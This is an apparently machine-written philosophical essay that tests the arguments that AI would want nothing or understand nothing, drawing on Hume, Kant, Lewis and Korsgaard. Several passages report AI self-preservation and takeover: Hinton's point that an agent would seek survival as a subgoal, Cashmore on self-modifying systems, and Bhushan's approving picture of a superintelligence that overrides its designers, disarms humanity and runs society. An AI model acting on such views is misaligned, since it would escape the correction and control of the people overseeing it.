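# Reason, motivation and intuition in artificial intelligence

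## The two claims and what their words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of engineering that builds machines to do work people do with their minds, such as answering questions, proving theorems, planning a journey or writing software. As these machines improve, people ask what would motivate them to act and whether they understand anything. Many answer using the concepts of reason, desire and intuition, which philosophers developed for human beings long before computers existed.

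Two claims about AI come up often. Bloggers and scientists have claimed that an AI would never turn against anyone, because it would want nothing. Catholic writers and a professor of story science have claimed that an AI does not understand the world, because all it can do is calculate. Both claims assume that an AI is a mind made only of reason.

### An AI that wants nothing

The reassuring argument, or no-drive argument, runs like this:

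1. An AI would be a pure reasoner: a mind that draws correct conclusions and has no desires, feelings or intuitions.
2. Reason alone moves no one to act.
3. So an AI would have no drive to act.
4. Conflict needs such a drive.
5. So an AI would not be confrontational.

Hardly anyone states it so baldly, though a 2013 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns comes close. The blogger observes that a computer does nothing without software, and that a laptop with more processing power than an ant's brain has never behaved like an ant, because nobody programmed it to. Animals are programmed too, by instincts that natural selection built up over hundreds of millions of years. Borrowing a line from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, the blogger argues that reason without instincts has no motivation of its own. In the blogger's view, a machine is about as likely to acquire a survival instinct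 by accident as a room of monkeys is to produce Shakespeare, so someone would have to program it in.

The blogger imagines a navigation AI whose impulses all concern navigation. It might enjoy success as much as people enjoy a meal, but it would face its own disassembly without dread. Since this AI does want something, the argument has two versions: a strict one, in which an AI has no goals at all, and a mild one, in which it has only the goals people give it. The conclusion follows easily from the strict version, because a machine that pursues nothing has nothing to fight over. The mild version requires showing that a machine pursuing a goal we gave it would not clash with anyone over that goal.

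Other writers make parts of the same case. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that people fear desire in AI rather than intelligence, and that chatbots have no desires to fear because they improvise by stringing together statistically likely words. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, argues that a takeover would require desires, plans and intentions, and that the AI of the time had only a poor imitation of these. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (2026), Ellis Cashmore traces the image of rebellious AI to our habit of crediting machines with human emotions and drives. But he adds that an unfeeling system could develop tendencies toward self-preservation if it modified its own code to compete for resources.

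The conclusion that a pure reasoner would be idle depends heavily on the premise that reason alone moves no one. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Humanity's Best Hope*, published in The Wire, the Indian public-interest lawyer Prashant Bhushan describes a future superintelligence as "pure intelligence devoid of emotions". That is very nearly a pure reasoner, but Bhushan thinks intelligence brings goals of its own, including preserving itself and solving whatever problems it meets. His machine would question the ends its designers gave it, take away humanity's weapons and run society. He welcomes this because he expects it to harm no one unnecessarily.

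### An AI that cannot understand

The dismissive argument, or no-understanding argument, is shorter:

1. Understanding the world needs intuition.
2. A machine has only reason.
3. So a machine does not understand the world.

Its most authoritative recent source is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments. The note takes from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas a distinction between *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement, and *intellectus*, an inward grasp of truth that comes before argument and grounds it. The human mind works in both ways, but AI, according to the note, stays within "a logical-mathematical framework". *AI and the intuition of truth* (2025), an article from the Catholic lay movement Communion and Liberation, explicitly concludes that intuiting the truth is a category that does not apply to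 AI.

Michel Yamagishi draws the same distinction in Jornal da Unicamp's *The Ability to See the Truth* (2026), where he says that reason walks and intellect sees. He writes that a machine can calculate without understanding, and compares it to people with savant syndrome, who may work out calendar dates very quickly without a matching grasp of the whole. He also complains that Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in written conversation, replaced the question of what intelligence is with the question of what it can display. Yamagishi's position is hard to test, because if intelligence is the perception of truth and performance doesn't measure it, nothing a machine does could count against his view.

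Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, reaches a similar conclusion without theology. In *From the Page* (2025), an excerpt from his book *Primal Intelligence*, he argues that computers run on logic and logic needs data, while human brains can act well with almost no data by using intuition, imagination, emotion and common sense. He thinks these depend on a physical operation of the animal neuron that no one could ever build from transistors. His barrier is therefore hardware, while the Vatican's is based on what kind of being a person is.

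"An AI would be a pure reasoner" and "a machine has only reason" describe the same imagined machine. Someone could accept both arguments and conclude that AI is harmless and shallow. Rejecting this picture of the machine removes a premise from each argument, but either conclusion might still be true for other reasons. The argument in Quanta Magazine, for instance, hardly needs a pure reasoner, because a machine that only predicts words might also want nothing.

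### Reason

The word "reason" covers at least three activities. The simplest is drawing conclusions. If all trains to Leeds stop at York and this train is going to Leeds, then it stops at York. The second is finding means to an end, as when a woman who wants to be in York by noon works out which train to catch. Philosophers call this instrumental reason, and it takes the end for granted. The third is judging ends, as when she asks whether York is worth the trip, or whether she ought to stay at home with a sick child. Finding means and judging ends are both part of practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do, but philosophers dispute whether reason can judge ends or whether one desire merely outweighs another.

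The premise that reason alone moves no one is more plausible for some kinds of reasoning than for others. Knowing that a train stops at York doesn't by itself make anyone go there. Working out the means to an end presupposes the end, which is why the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun can write, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal. The premise is harder to defend when reason judges ends. If reason can find that something is worth doing, and that finding can move whoever makes it, the premise is false. Hume denied that reason can do both, while Immanuel Kant held that it can. Their disagreement is over this premise, as is the more recent debate about whether a very intelligent machine would be moral.

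The no-understanding argument also depends on what "reason" means. It works only if "reason" is meant in the narrow sense of *ratio* and machines have that and nothing more. Fletcher counts statistics, induction and pattern finding as logic, so almost anything a computer does qualifies. The Vatican note at one point uses "rational", as applied to a human person, to include willing, loving and desiring. In that sense, a being with "only reason" would lack very little.

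Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that a logical system without a goal would endlessly produce pointless truths, such as "A implies A", "P or not P" and "if 4 is 5 then pigs can fly". Logic can be used to check a step but not to choose which step to take. Whether a pure reasoner could exist in a useful form therefore depends partly on whether a machine could reason *well* while wanting nothing, and whether it could settle on any decision without feeling.

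### Desire, drive and goal

A dieter turns down a slice of cake. Her hunger is a drive, a standing desire that arises without being taught. Her wish to lose weight is also a desire in the broad sense of a state that disposes someone to bring something about, though it may come with no feeling. Some philosophers wouldn't call a state without feeling a desire. Refusing the cake helps her lose weight, and losing weight helps her health, so both are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they serve something else. If she wants to be healthy for its own sake, health is her final goal.

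We can find a final goal by repeatedly asking why someone wants something. In Bhushan's example, a person wants money to buy some comfort and wants the comfort for some further reason, and the chain of reasons often ends in an emotion. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger uses the dieter to argue that reason picks only intermediate goals. He thinks she overrides one instinct to serve another, such as survival or finding a mate.

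These distinctions matter because "drive" has to mean the same thing throughout the no-drive argument. If it is meant strictly, the claim that conflict needs a drive looks doubtful. A bailiff may bear a debtor no ill will and still end up in a scuffle with him because someone gave the bailiff a job to do. But the bailiff has drives of his own, such as wanting his wages, so the example proves little about machines. If "drive" instead means any goal, the argument has to show that an AI would lack even the goals people give it, and its proponents mostly concede that an AI would have those.

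The first premise, that an AI has no desires, thus raises the question of what would count as a desire in a machine, and the premise that conflict needs a drive raises the question of how a goal might lead to conflict. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it must survive to finish what people asked of it. It would then pursue survival as an instrumental goal, not from instinct. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that a person sent for coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources to make sure they get it.

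### Intuition and understanding

"Intuition" usually means a judgement made without conscious inference. For example, an experienced nurse glances at a patient and knows that something is wrong because she has seen thousands of other patients, even if she cannot say which signs she noticed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based much of his criticism of early AI on this kind of trained recognition.

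Intuition can also mean direct insight into a truth. Someone who understands the sentence "a whole is greater than its part" sees that it must be true, without generalising from examples. The Vatican's *intellectus* is intuition of this kind. Kant used the word (in German, *Anschauung*) differently, for our acquaintance through the senses with particular things, such as this cup rather than the general concept of a cup. An intuition in his sense is not yet a judgement, but it gives a judgement something to be about.

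"A machine has no intuition" can therefore be three separate claims. If intuition means trained recognition, engineers can test the claim. If it means sensory acquaintance, the claim depends on whether a camera or a body would be enough, and the Vatican note emphasizes that AI has no body and learns from recorded human experience. If it means insight, much depends on whether such a faculty exists beyond training. Rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Able to Replace Us?*, makes the whole comparison of people and machines depend on this question. If human intuition is what a well-trained network does with its data, he sees no barrier in principle to a machine matching it. He leans toward the view that intuition is a kind of intellectual seeing, which a machine would lack, but he does not claim to have proved it.

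Trained recognition and direct insight both bear on the premise that a machine has only reason. The other premise, that understanding needs intuition, depends on what understanding is. A modest definition is grasping how things are connected well enough to explain them, predict them and handle new cases. Yamagishi would say this definition leaves out the most important part of understanding.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

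For some decades, the typical AI program resembled a pure reasoner. A programmer wrote rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, test for meningitis", and the program chained them together to reach conclusions. Every conclusion could be traced to the programmer's rules, and the program could not handle a case that the rules did not cover.

Today's chatbots are made differently. Each is built around a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody writes its rules. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run huge amounts of text through the network and have it assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gives the word that actually follows a probability *p* of 0.02, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log *p*, of about 3.9. If *p* were 0.5, the penalty would be about 0.7. The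 procedure averages the penalties over a large batch of text, then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the average. After many corrections, made over trillions of words and pieces of words, the network predicts text very well, and to do so it has learned a great deal about grammar, facts and how arguments go.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The network produces answers or attempts a task, and a person or an automatic check scores the result, for example by whether a piece of software passes its tests. The procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The word "reward" is misleading, because the reward is a number used to steer the adjustment, and the network need not receive or enjoy anything. Still, the finished system tends to bring about the sort of result that scored well,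 and this tendency is at least a candidate for a desire on the broad definition.

The Vatican note acknowledges that most current AI relies on statistical inference rather than logical deduction, and some pages later it confines AI to a logical-mathematical framework. Both statements can be true, since a neural network runs entirely on arithmetic. But a machine made of logical parts can still guess, make mistakes and go by resemblance, and Minsky warned against inferring how a whole machine behaves from how its parts work. He recalled that Edgar Allan Poe declared a chess-playing "machine" a fraud because it sometimes lost, on the theory that a real machine would be perfectly logical and never err.

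Critics of trained networks disagree about what is missing. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, compares a hand-coded arithmetic program with one that learned from examples. The hand-coded program has the rule that multiplication is repeated addition, while the trained one only approximates the right answers. The writer holds that the trained program does not understand arithmetic and so cannot explain its answers. The writer thus faults the trained machine for having too little step-by-step reasoning, whereas Yamagishi and the Vatican fault machines for having nothing beyond it.

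## Hume's argument that reason alone moves no one

The premise that reason alone moves no one comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume was attacking an old view that reason and passion conflict and that a good person follows reason. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces this view to Plato and the Stoics. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume tries to prove that reason alone can never motivate action or oppose a passion.

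In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume uses "passions" to mean states such as desire and aversion, grief and joy, hope and fear. In *Desire as belief II* (first published in 1996), the American philosopher David Lewis (1999) suggests calling them all desires and treating reason as the faculty that regulates belief. On this reading, Hume claims that our actions serve our desires and that we use our beliefs only to work out how to serve them.

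### Why reasoning leaves us indifferent

Hume recognises two kinds of reasoning. One deals with relations between ideas, as when we add numbers, and the other with causes and effects, which we learn about from experience. He argues that neither can start an action.

Hume gives the example of a merchant adding up his accounts with someone. The total interests the merchant only because he wants to know how much money will settle the debt. Without that wish, or some other, the total would be just another true statement about numbers. Arithmetic affects what he does by helping him judge causes and effects, such as whether a given sum will clear the debt, so Hume turns next to causal reasoning.

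Suppose a walker learns that the berries beside the path cause stomach cramps, and she stops picking them. She already had an aversion to cramps, and it spread to the berries when she learned of the connection. Hume says that in such cases reason only directs the impulse and does not produce it. If she had been indifferent to both berries and cramps, the connection between them could not have mattered to her.

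Hume argues by elimination, so his argument works only if his list of the kinds of reasoning is complete. He says reason is "nothing but the discovery of this connexion" between causes and effects, which leaves out judging whether an end is worth pursuing. Anyone who agrees with Kant that reason can judge ends will think Hume has assumed his conclusion here.

Hume next argues that reason cannot hold back a passion, because only a contrary impulse can do that. If reason could stop a hungry person from reaching for food, it would have to produce such an impulse, and that impulse could cause an action when nothing opposed it. Since reason can't cause an action, he concludes, it can't prevent one either. He therefore writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

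### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume supports this with a separate argument about representation. My belief that there is milk in the fridge represents the fridge as containing milk, and it is false if there is none. According to Hume, a passion represents nothing. His anger no more refers to anything else than his being over five feet tall does. To contradict the truth is to misrepresent something, so a passion cannot contradict truth or reason.

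Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or picks means that will not achieve the end, but he thinks the mistake then lies in a belief. Reason can even end a desire by removing the belief that supports it, without opposing the desire itself. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because she thinks it delicious stops longing for it when she learns that it isn't.

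For Hume, a preference is contrary to reason only if it involves a false belief. A man who would rather see the world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger makes no error of reasoning, and neither does one who accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. Nick Bostrom applies much the same idea to machines in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Hume's argument therefore gives no assurance that a machine that reasons perfectly will have acceptable goals.

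In *Reason is the Slave to the Passions*, Weltman notes that later philosophers have separated the question of whether anything but a passion can motivate a person from the question of whether people have reasons that none of their passions support, such as a reason to warn a stranger who is about to fall off a cliff. Someone could hold that a man who doesn't care about strangers has a reason to shout a warning but won't be moved to do it. The no-drive argument depends only on the claim about motivation.

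The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept. People are angry at someone and about something, and a desire for cake is about cake. Lewis defends Hume, but he treats both beliefs and desires as attitudes to propositions, meaning ways things might be. If both are about the world, Hume's defenders need another way to distinguish beliefs from desires.

### Calm passions

Hume argues that when people seem to follow reason against their desires, they are mistaking a calm passion for reason. A dieter who refuses cake she badly wants, and says afterwards that she listened to reason, has made this mistake. It is easy to make because calm passions, like reasoning, produce little feeling, and we know them mainly by their effects. Hume's examples are benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. He thinks that what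 we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

Lewis (1999) gives a modern case in *Desire as belief*, a paper from 1988. Your philosophy department must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good if Meane got the job. An opponent of Hume will say that your belief moved you against all your desires. Lewis answers that you had a warm desire to have Neiss as a colleague and a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can move people too.

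Hume thought that a calm passion, which involves very little feeling, could still be a strong motive. This casts doubt on the inference that an AI would want nothing because it would feel nothing. Bhushan's superintelligence, for example, has no emotions but still has plans for humanity.

Hume's followers are also open to a charge of cheating, because whenever someone seems to act on reason alone, they can say the person had a desire too calm to notice. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, a set of lecture notes, warns that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves one by definition. To make a substantial claim, Humeans need to describe desire as something more than whatever moved the person to act.

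### Beliefs fit the world, desires change it

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit, a difference usually described with a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

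Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, turned the metaphor into an argument. He defines the two states by how they respond when someone perceives that things are not as the state has them. A belief that there is butter in the fridge tends to disappear when its owner looks and sees none. A desire that there be butter in the fridge tends to survive the look, and disposes its owner to go and buy some. The argument then runs:

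1. To act for a reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that survives the perception that the goal is unmet and disposes one to achieve it.
3. A state like that is a desire, and no belief is like that.
4. So to act for a reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

Smith uses "reason" to mean whatever actually motivates someone. In Holton's example, a person who stands on your foot to hurt you has a motivating reason to stay there and a good reason, of a different kind, to get off.

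Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, criticized Smith's definition of belief. A driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle on the road ahead, but she knows about mirages and still believes that the road is dry. A contrary appearance therefore doesn't always end a belief. She would give up her belief only if she accepted the appearance as accurate. Accepting it would mean forming a new belief, so Smith's definition uses the notion of belief to explain what a belief is.

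Sobel and Copp also found states that Smith's test misclassifies. Fred remains sure that it won't rain even as enormous black clouds approach. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but stops wanting this once they start losing. Smith's test counts Fred's belief as a desire for dry weather and Sue's desire as a belief that her team will win.

Smith could reply that a belief only *tends* to give way, as sugar tends to dissolve even though it won't in water that is already saturated. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, does not think this helps. In Law's example, a lecturer draws two equal lines, measures them, and adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer to her. Law argues that we have no reason to think she has even a tendency to give up her belief that they are equal.

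Another option is to say that beliefs *ought* to fit the world and that the world ought to fit our desires, but there are many desires that nobody ought to satisfy. Sobel and Copp add that if a belief is a state that someone should hold only when it is true, we must already know how being true differs from being satisfied, which is the difference the metaphor was supposed to explain.

This is a problem for the definition, but nobody has shown that Fred's belief could get him out of his chair without an accompanying desire, and we can still tell the shopping list from the record in Anscombe's example. The problem matters more when the mind is unfamiliar. An engineer looking for desires inside a machine could not apply Smith's test and trust the result.

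### States that are both belief and desire

Some philosophers think that moral judgements are both beliefs and desires, a combination called a "besire". The judgement that racism is wrong looks like a belief, because a person can argue for it and be mistaken about it, yet it also seems to move people by itself. If besires exist, a moral judgement could move a mind without any separate desire, and a machine that only drew correct conclusions might acquire a motive along with them.

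Smith argued that a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, is incoherent because it would have to both disappear, as a belief, and persist, as a desire, when a person perceived that things were otherwise. Holton points out that this confuses two contents. The belief that racism is wrong gives way if someone shows that racism is not wrong. The accompanying desire is that there be less racism, rather than a desire to make racism wrong. A single state could therefore be both the belief and the desire without contradiction.

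Law credits a reply of this kind to the philosopher Margaret Little, and argues that even one content would be enough. Suppose he offers you a lot of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it. These are different sorts of reason, so one state can be subject to both without incoherence.

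Holton thinks Smith can only appeal to simplicity, arguing that we don't need besires if separate beliefs and desires explain everything people do. That is a respectable argument, but much weaker than a proof that besires are impossible.

### Desires produced by reasoning

Thomas Nagel raised a different objection to Hume in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He granted that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but denied that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, arise without deliberation. Nagel calls those we reach by deliberating "motivated desires". Wiest, writing in the student journal *Aporia*, retells one of Nagel's examples, in which a thirsty person puts a dime in a soda machine and wants to do so only because of the thirst and the belief that the machine sells drinks.

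A Humean can accept this example, since the thirst came before the reasoning. Nagel's cases about the future are harder for the Humean to explain. A woman who is not thirsty now packs water for tomorrow's walk because she knows she will be thirsty then. Nagel thinks that seeing she will have a reason tomorrow can motivate her today, and that her desire to pack the water results from that motivation. The Humean says that she has always had a desire for her own future comfort, so calm that she never noticed it.

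Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends the Humean theory that every action needs a desire and that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing one. Stephen Darwall's story of Roberta, a student, is meant as a counterexample to the second claim. Roberta has led a sheltered life until she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers, and she then gives up some of her time to support a boycott. Darwall says she need not have had any earlier desire that explains this. A Humean will say she always wanted people not to suffer but had not seen much suffering. Nothing Roberta could do seems likely to settle the matter, because each side can fit its account of her earlier desires to whatever she does.

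The no-drive argument needs both parts of Sinhababu's theory. If every action needs a desire but reasoning can create one from nothing, a machine might begin as a pure reasoner and reason its way into wanting something. Smith's argument from direction of fit does not rule this out, because it concerns what a motive is, not where motives come from. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), an early reply to Smith, objected that he had missed the central issue between the two sides.

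Smith later argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that judging an action good means judging that one would desire to do it if one were fully rational. According to Holton's summary, he added that rational agents will come to desire whatever they judge they would desire. So Smith, one of Hume's best-known modern defenders, allows that a being's own judgements could lead it to want things.

### Lewis's proof

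Lewis used mathematics to argue against one way that belief could determine desire. Under a thesis he called Desire as Belief, a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good, so working out what is good would be enough to settle what she wants. Lewis argued that no one could keep to this thesis while learning from evidence in the standard way.

Let C(A) be a person's credence in a statement A, or her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V(A) be how much she would welcome the news that A is true, on the same scale, and let G be the statement that A is good. Desire as Belief is the equation V(A) = C(G). The proof has four steps.

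1. The equation has to go on holding when she learns something. If she learns that A is true, her credence in G becomes C(G | A), her earlier credence in G given A. Her new value for A must equal that.
2. Lewis assumes that learning A does not change how much she values A.
3. Her old value for A was C(G) and her new one is C(G | A). If the value has not changed, C(G) = C(G | A). In other words, A and G are independent: finding out that A is true tells her nothing about whether it is good.
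4. Since the equation must survive everything she might learn, A and G must stay independent after every update.

Let A be "Meane gets the job" and G be "it would be good if Meane got the job". At the start she thinks the four possible combinations of A and G are equally likely, which makes A and G independent. Then a colleague who knows the facts tells her that at least one of them is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false, so A and G are no longer independent.

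| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the colleague speaks, her credence in G is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Her credence in G given A is also 1/2, because G is true in one of the two equally likely rows where Meane gets the job. After the colleague speaks, three rows remain and G is true in two of them, so her credence in G rises to 2/3. Her credence in G given A is still 1/2, because the two rows where Meane gets the job are still equally likely and G is true in only one of them. Under Desire as Belief, she should now value Meane's appointment at 2/3, but the steps above require 1/2.

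Saying that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help. If A and G are initially independent, and her credence in each is 1/10, the same news raises her credence in G to about 0.53 but leaves her credence in G given A at 0.10. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, agree that requiring only near-equality or proportionality does not avoid results of this kind.

### Ways round the proof

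Huw Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, kept the link between desire and belief but changed the equation. He proposed that a person's desire for A should match her credence that A is good *given A*, so that V(A) = C(G | A). In the example, this credence stays at 1/2 throughout, so no conflict arises. But a Humean can accept the new equation, because it fits a person who has a single unchanging desire, for good outcomes, and who values each thing by how likely it is to bring one about. John Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, similarly argued that Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should hold that a rational person desires things according to their expected goodness. This thesis may also fail, because *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* presents a proof that it and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

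Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's mathematics but question his assumption that "good" lets G remain the same statement throughout the proof. If "it would be good if Meane got the job" means "I approve of Meane getting the job", the sentence expresses a different statement once the colleague's news changes her attitudes. Her credence of 2/3 was in the old statement, so it no longer has to match her desire.

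A drawback of this view is that if you say that hiring Meane would be good and I deny it, we don't contradict each other, because each of us is reporting an attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds can take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and so still have something to discuss. They think this reply works more easily for "right", if the right action is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences. Lewis had foreseen a reply of this kind and thought it too easy a victory, because it doesn't make G the statement that A is *objectively* good.

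Others reject the assumption in the second step. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) sets out Lewis's argument using an update like the colleague's news, and argues that his own decision theory conflicts with that assumption. The theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Once she is certain that Meane has the job, hearing it again is no longer news, so its value to her has changed. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also concludes that the proof rests on a false assumption. But dropping the assumption does not save the simple equation, because the 2015 paper offers a separate counterexample to every version with only two levels of goodness.

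More importantly for machines, the same paper points out that Desire as Belief is a claim about how a rational person's desires and beliefs correspond, and that a Humean could accept it without thinking that beliefs motivate action. Lewis's result therefore counts against one proposed equation between desire and belief, but leaves open whether a being that reasons about what is good will come to want it.

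### What a pure reasoner would do

If Hume is right that reasoning never creates a desire from nothing, a pure reasoner would do nothing. It would not attack anyone or resist being switched off, but it also would not answer a question, look for evidence or design a vaccine, since people do those things for the sake of some end. Lewis says that if we had no desires to serve, nothing would move us to do one thing more than another, and whatever happened would be entirely unmotivated.

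A machine without desires could still cause harm, just as a landslide can bury a village. If the machine were connected to a power station, its outputs could do damage even though it had no motive to. Hume's argument would support the conclusion that a pure reasoner isn't confrontational, but not that it is safe.

Hume's view does not imply that an AI would be a pure reasoner. He argued that reason cannot motivate action without passions, and the humans he described have both. Whether an AI has anything like a passion depends on how its builders made it and on what counts as a desire. A system that answers questions and keeps correcting a program until it passes its tests does more than Hume would expect of reason alone, if any of this counts as action.

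## Kant's reply, and whether a very intelligent machine would be moral

Immanuel Kant, writing about half a century after Hume, defended the opposite view, that reason alone can move people to act. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he asks whether pure reason is enough by itself to determine the will (to settle what someone sets out to do), or whether it always needs help from something we know only by experience, such as a desire. He answers that pure reason is "practical of itself alone".

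### Acting on a principle

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant holds that only rational beings act on their idea of a law, as a woman does when she keeps a promise because she thinks promises bind her. A stone falls according to the law of gravity but has no idea of that law. Kant calls the ability to act on an idea of a law the will. Since deriving an action from a principle requires reason, he concludes that the will is nothing but practical reason.

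Many principles depend on what a person wants. "Work hard while you are young, so that you will not be poor when you are old" is good advice, but a man who expects an inheritance, or does not expect to grow old, can ignore it. Kant calls such rules hypothetical imperatives. They leave open whether the end is good. Kant remarks that a doctor's rules for curing a patient and a poisoner's rules for killing someone serve their purposes equally well. Hume would have little objection to this.

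A categorical imperative, by contrast, requires an action whatever the person wants. Kant works out what such a rule would have to be like:

1. A moral law must hold for every rational being.
2. What pleases a being varies from one to another, and only experience can show what it is.
3. So no principle that depends on wanting some object can be a moral law.
4. Without the object, all that remains of a principle is its form, that is, whether it could serve as a law for everyone.

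The moral law therefore requires us to act only on a maxim (Kant's word for the principle a person acts on) that could also be a law for everyone. Suppose a man's maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means, and he is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. If everyone could deny holding a deposit that nobody can prove was made, no one would leave deposits, so the maxim would destroy the practice it exploits. The man can work this out without considering his feelings about the dead owner or the heirs.

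Kant relies on two examples to argue that the result can also move him. In the first, a man says that his lust is irresistible. Kant asks whether he could control it if a gallows stood outside the house, ready for him as soon as he had satisfied it. Obviously he could, and Hume would explain this by the man's love of life. In the second, his ruler threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he has to admit that he could. Kant thinks the man knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to.

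The second example shows at most what the man believes about himself. A Humean can say that if the man did refuse, a calm passion such as benevolence outweighed his love of life. Kant does not claim that examples can prove the Humean wrong. He concedes that when someone keeps a promise, apparently from duty alone, the real motive may be a secret fear of disgrace. He also does not derive the moral law from anything more basic. He calls our awareness of it a "fact of reason", so he has little to offer a reader who looks inward and finds no such awareness.

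### Korsgaard on two kinds of doubt

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986) that Hume's followers have a weaker case against Kant than they suppose. She distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Content skepticism is doubt about whether reason can guide us on what to do. Someone might suspect, for instance, that Kant's universal-law test never rules anything out. Motivational skepticism is doubt about whether reason could move anyone to act. Korsgaard argues that motivational skepticism has no independent force, because it always rests on content skepticism.

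Korsgaard agrees with Hume's followers that a reason for action must be able to motivate people, but adds that it need only do so insofar as they are rational. A man with toothache might want relief, know that a dentist could provide it, and have the afternoon free, yet stay at home. Hume would have to say that the man did not really want relief, or wanted something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may be irrational, and that rage, grief or illness might explain why the reason failed to move him. We can even imagine a being that is good at working out the means to its ends but is never moved by its conclusions.

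Even instrumental reasoning moves only people who are rational enough to respond to it, so if a moral reason doesn't move someone, it doesn't follow that there was no such reason. If there are rational requirements beyond finding means to our ends, a rational person will respond to them, just as a rational person believes the conclusion of a sound argument. To resist this step, a Humean has to deny that there are any such requirements, which is content skepticism.

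The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a reason can motivate someone only through something already in their "subjective motivational set". According to Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Korsgaard replies that Williams has no right to assume this set contains only desires and ends. It might also contain a capacity to respond to reason, which every rational being would have.

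Humeans have answers to parts of this. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* accounts for people like the man with toothache by distinguishing how strong a desire is in general from how strongly it motivates someone at a given moment. His fear of the drill may generally be weaker than his wish for relief, yet motivate him more that afternoon. If that works, Humeans can allow for irrational action without giving reason any power of its own.

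Russell's main objection is that Korsgaard never explains where the motive force comes from. A belief need not set a body in motion, but a practical reason must, so the comparison with sound arguments fails on the crucial point. Russell compares this to holding a flame to something flammable. If it doesn't catch, we may learn that it was damp, but that doesn't explain how dry things burn. Similarly, Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people, but when reasons do move them, she says only that the people were rational. Kant took the problem more seriously, but his solution involved a kind of causation outside the world of experience, and Russell notes that modern Kantians have generally given it up.

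A simpler argument for Kant's side is that Hume's followers choose convenient examples. The belief that a train goes to the airport doesn't imply that you should board it, because you may want to avoid the airport. *Moral Motivation*, a post on the blog Fake Nous, points out that the belief that going to the airport is *good* is different, since it already picks out a goal. This seems right, but someone can believe that going to the airport is good and still not board the train.

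Korsgaard's argument is conditional, and she does not establish that reason requires anything beyond finding means. But her argument does change what defenders of the no-drive argument have to prove. They have to show that reason places no requirements on ends, not just that conclusions differ from motives.

### What a Kantian pure reasoner would do

Kant says the moral law applies to every being with reason and a will, not only to humans. Humans experience it as a command because they have inclinations that conflict with it. A being without such inclinations would have what Kant calls a holy will. It would do what reason requires as a matter of course, and the word "ought" would be out of place.

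The pure reasoner of the no-drive argument looks much like this. Hume would expect it to do nothing, whereas Kant would expect it always to do right, provided it has a will. Kant describes a will as a power to bring things about through one's idea of a rule, so a program that reasoned well but lacked this power would not have a will.

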